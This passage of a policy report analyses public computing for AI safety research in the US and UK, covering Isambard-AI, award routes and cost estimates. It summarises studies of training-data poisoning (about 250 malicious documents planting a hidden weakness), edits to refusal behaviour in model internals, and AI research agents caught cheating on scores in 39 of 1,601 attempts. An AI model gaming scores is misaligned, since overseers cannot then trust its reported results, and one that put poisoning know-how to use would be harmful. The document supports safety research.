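Two research institutes that are often critical of the technology industry, AI Now and Data & Society, warned in 2021 that NAIRR could strengthen the largest technology companies if it relied on their cloud services. Researchers would learn to use those companies' products and build their work around them. The pilot's donations also raised a problem for safety research, because some of the donors develop the models that researchers want to examine. A donor decides how much to give, for which products and for how long. The effect on research is hard to judge, because a scientist who avoids a question that might displease a donor leaves no record of doing so.

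Donated computing also runs out. At a low price of $2 an hour, Microsoft's $20 million would have bought only 10 million GPU-hours, and once researchers had used them, the company would have had to decide whether to give more. Federal machines are temporary too. Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024, less than a year after the pilot began, because it had reached the end of its service life.

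NSF has since given the programme a more permanent organisation. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that NSF launched an operations centre in September 2026 to expand access to computing and other resources. A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for regional hubs, where state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will jointly provide computing. The hubs extend the pooling method to more donors. Their stated purpose is to make scientific discoveries using AI and to train people to use it, which is a large shift in emphasis from the pilot's first call.

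California has planned a public cluster, CalCompute, in a 2025 law that also regulates the largest AI developers. Its stated purpose is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A consortium is supposed to send the legislature a design by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute does not yet have a machine for researchers to use.

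### Buying Isambard-AI and Dawn

AIRR's main machine, Isambard-AI, is at the University of Bristol, which built it with HPE and Nvidia. The smaller one, Dawn, is at Cambridge and uses Intel chips. The government announced most of the money for Isambard-AI in November 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park.

A minister later told Parliament how the two machines had grown, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn had about 400 chips available to a few early users. A year later both were open, with about 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI and 1,024 in Dawn. Isambard-AI therefore reached full service about 20 months after its funding was announced, nearly the same time as ASCI Red took. Like Lux, Isambard-AI used a chip already in production, which avoided the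 main cause of Aurora's long delay.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. That is about £41,000 per chip, but the university gives it as the price of the whole facility, so it probably covers much more than chips. The cost of AIRR's first phase is less certain. The contract notice for its evaluation, in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, puts the programme at £250 million. The UK Government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) puts the first phase at £300 million, and neither source explains the difference.

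The British government left the purchasing to what it calls its delivery partners, who ordered complete systems and received the parts in stages. According to Parallel Parliament, a member of Parliament asked in May 2026 when the partners had bought the chips, and the minister replied that his department did not hold the dates. AI chips lose value quickly, so an auditor would need the dates to judge whether the price was fair. GAO had found more serious gaps in the US Department of Energy's records in the 1990s.

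### Who gets time on the machines

AIRR is free for British scientists, public bodies and smaller companies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs most of the competitions for computing time. The table compares the awards from these competitions with those made to start-ups through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund. The fourth column shows how many GPUs each award would keep in use for its whole length.

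| Route | GPU-hours per project | Length | GPUs in constant use | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | Includes eight industrial sectors |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | Smaller companies |
| Six-month call | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | The government's five "missions" |
| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 | AI for science |
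| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | — | — | British start-ups |

The details of the Gateway, Rapid Access and AI Open Access routes come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and UKRI's notices. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the limit for start-ups.

A Gateway award equals about five GPUs, hardly more than the typical academic AI researcher already has. It is still useful because the researcher can use hundreds of chips at once and finish in a day or two. At the other end, 1.4 million GPU-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 11 days. This is also the smallest amount of time a customer can buy on Lux. The median INCITE award on Frontier is twice as large.

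UKRI set aside about 2 million GPU-hours across both machines for the six-month call, enough for 13 to 40 projects depending on how much each received. This was about 4% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. None of UKRI's awards includes money for staff.

AIRR's organisers wanted to award computing time much faster than traditional programmes do. Alam (2025), describing the system that manages the awards, says the aim is "Days to Weeks – NOT months to years", because a competitor may publish first while a researcher waits for a computer. The government's call for the first users of the full Isambard-AI opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later. Applicants answered 17 questions, and a panel of independent AI researchers judged the answers. For Gateway projects, UKRI promises to provide computing as soon as it approves an application. A researcher who wanted to examine a worrying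 new model could therefore start far sooner than under INCITE, whose next large awards might be more than a year away.

AI safety is not a named priority in these competitions. The June 2025 call listed fundamental AI research, biology, new materials, and defence and national security. The priorities in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the notice for AI Open Access, include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and the use of AI to make discoveries. The six-month call favoured projects that would help the economy, the health service, clean energy, equal opportunity or "safer streets", the government's term for less crime.

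Safety researchers are eligible. Interpretability could count as fundamental AI research, for example, and a study of how criminals might misuse a model could count as national security research. But applicants would have to present their work as something other than safety research, and reviewers who followed the priorities would have a reason to prefer a project on fusion.

### The London Economics evaluation

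The government paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to evaluate whether AIRR had met its objectives, which include more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The evaluation, published in November 2026, covers the period when the universities were setting up the machines and the first months of operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes its main findings. London Economics called the speed of the work "remarkable" compared with other government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects across 43 institutions. In a survey of users, the vast majority said that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

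The dates strongly support the praise for speed. The survey results are weaker evidence because the users surveyed had all won free time on a powerful computer. Unsuccessful applicants might have judged the effort of applying differently. Users can also credit AIRR with products that would have appeared anyway on rented chips. None of the findings that Salmon reports concerns safer AI, although this was one of the objectives in the contract.

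London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the study period, but that demand was beginning to look "constrained by system capacity". It attributed this particularly to the time promised to start-ups through Sovereign AI. Each start-up with a full award gets 1 million GPU-hours, about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly total, so a few dozen of them could use most of the machine's time.

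The University of Bristol, by contrast, reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could satisfy. Both accounts could be true, because applicants can be turned away from a call with a fixed budget while the machine still has idle chips, especially in its first months. The evaluation also ends earlier than the university's figures. In January 2026 more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI, according to a minister's parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament. By July the university counted about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users over the first year. If 1,000 projects had shared the machine equally for that year, each would have had about five GPUs, despite the government's preference for big bets.

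The government published two other studies at about the same time. The first estimated that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. The second, by the consultancy Technopolis, forecast that British demand would rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. The 15% estimate is hard to reconcile with the estimate of current demand, because Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, about 0.1% of that demand, and no other national machine is nearly large enough to make up the difference. Technopolis may have meant a share of users instead of hours. It also warned that its survey probably over-represented users of the national machines.

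### Falling behind without slowing down

In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the 11th-fastest computer in the TOP500 ranking, and Dawn was 92nd. A year later they were 15th and 117th because newer machines had overtaken them. Both had the same number of chips in April 2026 as when they opened. One of the newer machines, Lux, entered the list one place above Isambard-AI with fewer chips. The ranking uses the Linpack benchmark, which is a poor guide to AI work, and many companies never enter their largest AI clusters. Isambard-AI and Dawn have therefore probably fallen further behind the leading developers than the ranking suggests.

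The government plans to multiply AIRR's capacity by 20 between 2025 and 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", at a cost of more than £1 billion. The starting figure equals almost 4 petaFLOP/s for each chip in Isambard-AI, which is close to the maximum that Nvidia advertises for very low-precision numbers under favourable conditions and several times what a training run normally achieves. The multiple matters more than the unit, because the government expected in the same roadmap that demand for computing at the frontier of AI would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If both forecasts came true, AIRR's capacity would shrink about 500-fold relative to demand at the frontier.

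ASCI stayed current by ordering each new machine before the previous one was finished, and Britain has started to do the same. In January 2026 the UK Government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful. Dell and AMD supplied the new machine, Zenith. By November 2026 researchers had thanked its operators in *Placing the Control Plane*, a paper on training models across several supercomputers. AIRR now has chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which protects it against problems at any one supplier, but researchers may have to adapt their software when they move between machines.

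A much larger AIRR machine is due in 2030. The government has announced £750 million for it, including £400 million for specialised chips, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The roadmap also provides for rented cloud computing and partnerships with companies that might build or operate some of the new machines, so AIRR may come to resemble Lux more than ASCI. The roadmap would also correct a weakness of the ASCI contracts by having UKRI collect a library of programs that researchers use, so that buyers can test new computers on these instead of relying on theoretical speeds. If the library included some typical safety experiments, buyers could check that a new machine suited such work.

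### What safety researchers received

The largest promise to safety research in either country is the British government's guarantee of computing time for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control them. Ministers announced it in July 2025, in the roadmap and in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2025* (2025). AISI has its own track, separate from UKRI's competitions, and decides how to use the time. This resembles the reserved sections that the weapons laboratories had on ASCI's computers. But the government did not commit to a number of hours or a share of the machines, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guarantee is generous or whether the government has kept it.

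Published projects are better evidence. Two of the ten in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* are about AI safety. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out how much malicious text an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. Most people had assumed that larger models would need more. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough at every size. An outside group could not have discovered this by testing finished models, because the experiment required control over each model's training data. However, the study was not fully independent, because Anthropic develops AI models itself.

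The other project came from Geodesic Research, a small non-profit group in Cambridge. The group tested whether models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about AI that misbehaves. It trained several models that differed only in their training text about AI, then gave them thousands of questions, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the share of unsafe answers from 45% to 9%. According to the university, OpenAI has since used the group's training texts in its own experiments.

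The university gives the computing time for several other projects, including 180,000 GPU-hours for analysing video and more than 500,000 for language models in Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages, but not for these two. The size of Geodesic's models allows a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and read about a quarter as much text as Meta's Llama 2, or some 500 billion tokens:

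6 × 6.9 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

If each GPU sustained 400 teraFLOP/s, about 40% of its peak for this kind of work, one model would have taken about 14,000 GPU-hours, more than a Gateway award provides. Geodesic trained at least four models from scratch, which would have taken nearly 60,000 GPU-hours, not counting failed runs and later experiments. That is about 0.1% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year.

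Isambard-AI made the experiment possible, but Geodesic did not have enough computing time to train each model several times from different random starting points, which would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance. It also chose to train several fairly weak models instead of fewer strong ones, so it could not study behaviour that only more capable models show, such as pretending to share their trainers' goals. As the researchers acknowledge, their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones, so the experiment left open whether the result holds for the models that people actually use.

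*Alignment Pretraining* thanks the Bristol centre, a company called Cambridge Inference and one named individual for access to the machine. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the group thanks AISI for granting it time and writes that the work would otherwise have been impossible. Neither paper mentions winning one of UKRI's competitions. AISI may therefore be the most practical source of computing time for outside safety researchers, since its staff understand the subject and do not have to weigh safety proposals against fusion research. But this gives one government institute a great deal of influence over which independent projects can happen. A researcher who wanted to show that AISI's own tests were inadequate would have to ask AISI for computing time or enter competitions that have other priorities.

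Other safety projects have had to combine several sources of computing. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by the non-profit group EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes its safeguards harder to undo. The researchers prepared the data with GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and used the Isambard cluster only later, when they tried to undo the safeguards.

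### What owning the machines changed

NAIRR's pilot started with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, and Isambard-AI started with 5,448 chips of the same generation. Isambard-AI's chips are in one place on one fast network, so a single project can use thousands of them together. In ASCI's terms, Britain bought a capability machine, while the American pool could mostly do capacity work. UKRI has used this advantage cautiously. Even its largest award would run on only 320 GPUs if researchers spread it over six months.

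Owning the machines also let the British government decide whose work came first. It could guarantee time to AISI without asking a donor, and it could promise start-ups so much time that other users may soon have to wait. A pool can also give priority to safety, as NSF did in the pilot's first call, before Britain had a full machine to offer. Ownership made the government's priorities easier to enforce but did not lead it to choose safety over economic growth.

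A publicly owned machine is more dependable than a donation for as long as the machine lasts. Isambard-AI can provide up to 48 million GPU-hours every year, nearly five times what Microsoft's credits would have bought in total at $2 an hour. But Britain had to pay £225 million before most researchers could use any of it, and replacing the machine will depend on whoever is in government at the time. The Labour government and its Conservative predecessor, for example, argued for a long time over whether anyone had set aside the money for the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

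Donors can supply access to their own models, which a public machine cannot. Geodesic trained its models on Isambard-AI, but in its second project it used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write training texts and grade the results. The University of Bristol bases its case for sovereign AI on an episode in 2026, when British companies suddenly lost access to a leading model because of a decision made in another country. "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch," it warned. Britain owned Isambard-AI but could not have used it to restore that access, because it did not own the model's weights.

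## How much computing safety research needs

The computing a safety project needs depends on whether researchers query a finished model, examine its internals, retrain it, train a new one, or use AI agents to do the research. Geodesic Research used about 0.1% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity to train four models from scratch, and many safety projects need far less. Repeating one of the largest commercial training runs would occupy the whole machine for about seven years.

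### What a GPU-hour costs

Figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) give a rough idea of what the largest customers pay for computing. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. Its computing power grew during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If it averaged about a million over the year, OpenAI had nearly 9 billion GPU-hours and paid about $2 for each.

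Small customers rarely get such good terms. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for grant applications that closed in October 2026, warns that prices are rising. The costs below all assume $2 per GPU-hour, and an academic group would probably pay more.

### Questioning, examining and retraining models

Prompting a trained model is usually the cheapest kind of safety research. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane) estimates the cost of an early study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. The study probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received answers of similar length. At OpenAI's price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, that came to about $24.

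Tests have become longer now that models reason at length and work as agents. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to write 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. Even at a tenth of the speed GPUs reach in training, that would take about 100 GPU-hours and cost $200. If each of the 10,000 tasks took a million tokens, the cost would rise to $20,000.

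Examining a model's internals requires its weights, but not necessarily many GPUs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery and falling for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). Each proposed method had about half an hour of training on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

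The agents defended against jailbreaks by combining retraining with an interpretability technique that finds and edits a pattern in the model's internal numbers that controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers can therefore change a small model's internals and retrain it for about $1. Both cost more on larger models. Some interpretability tools are themselves models that researchers have to train on an enormous record of another model's internal numbers.

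The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training with all of them at half an hour each would have taken about 800 GPU-hours and cost $1,600, not counting the tests afterwards.

### AI agents as researchers

The agents cost more than their experiments. For each fault, Chen and colleagues first had four agents survey the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model with it and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results before trying again. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five could cost up to $960 per fault. Training the model with roughly 150 methods cost about $150.

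The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. A public machine could supply the GPUs for such experiments, but its users would still have to pay a company for the agents or make do with open models.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. But the agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Where a benchmark can score the answer, computing can now supply much of the research labour.

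Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these faults because each trial has to run for a long time. If each trial used a GPU for two days instead of half an hour, 150 trials would take 7,200 GPU-hours and cost about $14,000.

### Training a model from scratch

Training costs much more because the model has to process an enormous amount of text. For each token, it takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose, as an illustration, that a safety group wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, and that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

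6 × 70 billion × 1.5 trillion = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

6.3 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 440,000 GPU-hours

The run would cost about $900,000 and take a little over three days on all of Isambard-AI. Training on ten times as much text, as some developers do, would multiply the cost by ten.

An experiment usually needs more than one run. To test whether a change in the training text makes a model safer, the group would have to train the model with and without the change. It would also have to repeat each version from several random starting points, which Geodesic could not afford. Six runs, three for each version, would take 2.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.3 million. That is nearly twice the largest award from UK Research and Innovation, or about 20 days on all of Isambard-AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according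 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends the cost of the six runs in a little over an hour.

The largest commercial runs are several hundred times bigger than one of these. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. With the same GPUs, a run of that size would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 145 days on 100,000 GPUs and cost about $700 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done it in about eight days by using all its computing for that run. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest ones have probably used more than Grok 4.

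These estimates leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A safety programme that divided its computing the same way would need more than twice the amount estimated above.

| Work | Computing | Cost | What researchers need from the developer |
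|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short questions to GPT-3 | — | $24 | Public access |
| Retraining a small model once | 0.5 GPU-hours | $1 | Weights |
| Agents working on one fault | About 75 GPU-hours, plus up to 240 agent-hours | Up to $1,100 | Weights, and public access to a capable agent |
| Geodesic's four models | Nearly 60,000 GPU-hours | $120,000 | Nothing |
| Six runs of a 70-billion-parameter model | 2.6 million GPU-hours | $5.3 million | Nothing |
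| One run the size of Grok 4's | 350 million GPU-hours | $700 million | Nothing, unless they want to repeat the developer's own run |

A machine like Isambard-AI could therefore handle everything except the last row. Its planners would also have to decide how long researchers can wait, as the Livermore scientists did for weapons simulations in 1994. Finishing the six runs within a month would take about 3,600 GPUs.

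### Computing, people or access

People who want to help independent safety researchers disagree about whether computing, skilled staff or access to models is scarcest. The costs above suggest that it depends on the size of the experiment.

Small experiments are limited more by researchers' time than by computing. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on an idea earned $1,200, while training a small model to test it cost about $1, so more GPUs would hardly have helped. By contrast, one run of the 70-billion-parameter model costs as much as paying that researcher for nearly three years.

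Surveys cannot show how many researchers would do the larger experiments if they could. The typical academic AI researcher in the 2024 survey had about four GPUs, on which the 70-billion-parameter run would take more than 12 years. Such a researcher has no reason to plan that experiment or queue for it, so surveys can miss this demand. The British demand forecast of 2026 may instead overstate demand, because its survey probably over-represented people who already used the national machines.

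The amount of computing that safety researchers use when they have a large supply is more informative. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of that was for research and development, 6% would be about 36,000 H100s, more than six times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

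This figure is rough because it combines two dates and Anthropic's staff sorted a single week's work as best they could. Some of that work may also have been routine testing before a release. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that safety researchers have little use for large machines. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic added a caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so its share of the computing does not measure the effort behind it.

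Computing and people also make each other more useful. Researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). In one model Tadepalli uses, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling computing alone would then raise progress by 37%, doubling labour alone would raise it by 46%, and doubling both would double it. The model describes progress inside an AI developer, and nobody knows whether the same exponents apply to safety research. If they did, agents that multiplied a group's labour by ten would make each extra GPU-hour about three and a half times as valuable.

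Agents could therefore make computing, rather than people, the main shortage. But someone still has to check their work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research have no clear measure of success. Agents could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and a developer might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not deceptive.

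Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that benchmarks can measure. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. Extra computing for agents would produce more findings for skilled people to check, and on questions without a benchmark, checking could easily become the slowest part of the research.

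### The case for providing models

In a 2022 blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued for giving researchers access to AI models. They were responding to plans for NAIRR, which mainly covered computing and data. They predicted that companies would increasingly let outsiders use their best models only through an online interface, to earn money and to prevent misuse. Researchers with plenty of GPUs would then still be unable to study the most important models.

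They also argued that studying an existing model was far cheaper than building one. Training one large model then cost about $9.5 million. For the same amount, the government could have given each of the country's roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI five times the computing that the GPT-3 bias study used. They thought universities were well suited to this work because academics are more interested in understanding models than in selling them.

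Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed that NAIRR run a platform for hosting models. Researchers could spend their computing budgets on these models or on models hosted by companies. The platform would let researchers retrain models and do interpretability research as well as send queries, but they would have to apply separately to use the riskiest models. Since companies might be reluctant to take part, the platform could start with models from universities and offer companies payment and strong security.

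The prediction was right about the leading closed models, but many capable models have since come out with weights that anyone can download. Foresight Institute even says that researchers no longer need closed models and instead lack computing. The disagreement is largely about whether findings from an open model hold for a closed one. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested carried over to somewhat larger open models, which is encouraging but does not show that they would work on a much more capable model with different training.

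In one of their experiments, they had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults in an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples. An outside group could not have done this experiment even with a large public machine, because only Anthropic had the early version.

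Public computing is therefore most useful to researchers who train their own models, because they need the most computing. Those who study open models need less, but still more than many universities provide. For research on closed models, a government would help more by negotiating access than by buying GPUs.

### Donated and reserved computing

Charities supply some of the computing that safety researchers use. The Center for AI Safety provides a shared cluster, so each group doesn't have to manage its own servers. Foresight Institute prefers to help people own small machines. It argues that researchers who rent expose their data and could lose access if a cloud company or a government used the computing for something else.

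Its grants are typically between $30,000 and $100,000. The larger sum would rent 50,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than Geodesic used for its four models, or buy a handful of chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. This is enough to question, examine and retrain many open models. Renting as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has would cost about $95 million a year. The richest donors could pay that, but it would be a very large commitment.

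Companies also give researchers credits for using their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for Geodesic. Credits suit research that consists of querying models or running agents, but they usually do not let researchers examine or freely alter the model.

A government could instead require developers to set aside computing for safety. In August 2026, the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed this in *How to pace the US frontier* as part of a plan to slow AI development. Developers would have to use at least 5% of their computing, and later perhaps 25%, for safety research that they publish, or donate that computing to outside safety organisations.

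The publication requirement is meant to solve an enforcement problem. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and much research improves both safety and capability. If a company had to publish everything it did with the reserved computing, it would pay the full cost of any improvement and share the benefit with its competitors. But the company might keep its best code out of the safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve some secrecy.

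The five developers that Epoch AI tracks had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that is about 306,000, or 56 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI, and would cost about $5.4 billion a year to rent. But a developer could meet the rule entirely with its own published research, so independent researchers might receive nothing. A rule meant to help them would need to set a minimum donation and have someone other than the developers distribute it.

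Auditors would also need reliable records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours of every job, along with details such as who ran it and on which model, then publish totals for each type of work. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the error could exceed the entire initial 5% for safety.

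### Gan's model of one developer

In a November 2026 paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a developer should take the computing it reserves for safety research from customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. He models a single developer during the 18 months between the first AI that fully automates programming and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start, 50% of the developer's computing goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

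In every month there is some danger that people permanently lose control of AI, and the danger grows as the models improve. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period and calls the total H. The probability of catastrophe is then:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so early research protects more of the period than late research does. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example when the developer observes models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

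Speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples the computing but speeds up learning by only 36%. In Gan's main example, taking this extra computing from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of it early lowers the probability to 51%, at the same total cost to customers.

Taking the computing from capability research also delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for the benefits of those models. Which source is better depends on how much computing customers could use once capability research ended. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, the computing should come from them now. Below that, capability research should contribute too. The answer also depends on how much computing capability research already uses, because a small cut barely slows a large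 research program. When research's share is above about 64%, capability research is the better source however much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that a company in this position should slow its capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and internal work.

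The fall from 75% to 51% is based on an illustrative example and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from AI Futures Project, which had made it up "for the sake of example". The same example supposed that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause in which safety research continued, and worked backwards to find how productive the research would have to be. This implies that a year of safety research at the original 5% share removes almost two-thirds of all later danger. No experiment supports this figure, and much of the benefit of extra computing depends on it.

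Gan also tried other values. The table shows the results if the developer raises safety's share to 14.5% by reducing customers' share, and keeps it there.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed value | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

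If safety research is a quarter as productive as he assumed, tripling its computing lowers the risk by about one percentage point instead of 17. The choice between customers and capability research depends less on these guesses. The 63.5% threshold stays the same if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, but it changes greatly with another assumption, how much customers value extra computing.

In Gan's model, the developer does all the safety research, using its own computing. A public machine would add computing at taxpayers' expense, without taking any from customers or capability research. Independent researchers using it might also find errors that the developer's staff had missed or had reason to ignore, a benefit the model leaves out.

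## An ASCI-style programme for safety research, step by step

ASCI's managers knew who needed the answers and how fast a computer had to be before they asked any company for a bid. A public programme for AI safety research could make its decisions in the same order. Several of those decisions would be different, because the government is now a small customer and the most important models belong to companies.

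### A customer who needs the answers

ASCI's customer was Defense Programs, whose laboratories reported to the president on the weapons every year. The head of a safety programme could have a similar duty to publish a yearly judgement of how dangerous the leading AI models are and which of their developers' safety claims outsiders have managed to check.

The nearest American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's budget in mid-2025 at $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo proposes a much larger centre called CAISI+. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to add warnings to the daily intelligence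 briefing. The centre would also report to Congress every year, which is the closer match to ASCI because the report is due even when there is no crisis.

British experience supports starting with a customer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has guaranteed computing time, while the competitions open to everyone else do not list safety as a priority. But a customer that controls the money can steer researchers away from its own mistakes. FAS proposes that GAO review the centre after three years and that the National Academies judge its scientific rigour. The centre would probably need both reviews, because in 1999 outside experts praised ASCI's science while auditors could not tell whether the programme was on schedule.

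### From an experiment to a number of chips

Livermore's scientists derived ASCI's target from one simulation and the four days an analyst could wait for it. The equivalent for AI could be six training runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, to test whether a change in the training text makes it safer. At 1.5 trillion tokens a run, Isambard-AI could finish them in about 20 days, so this experiment would not justify a new machine. Suppose instead that researchers used ten times as much text, as some developers do, and wanted the results within 90 days so that they could run a follow-up in the same year:

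6 runs × 4.4 million GPU-hours ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 12,000 GPUs

This figure depends on assumptions about the size of the model, the amount of text and how long researchers wait for the result. The size matters most, because larger models usually also need more text. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need 1.2 million GPUs, or more than two-thirds of all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

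The programme therefore could not keep copying the largest models. It could train smaller models of several sizes and look for a trend, as AISI and Anthropic did in their study of malicious training data. Such a trend is weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

A budget of $1 billion would cover the 12,000 GPUs. Isambard-AI cost about $53,000 per chip, including the whole facility. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 19,000 GPUs, roughly half the number Anthropic may use for its own safety research.

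### Owning, renting and sharing

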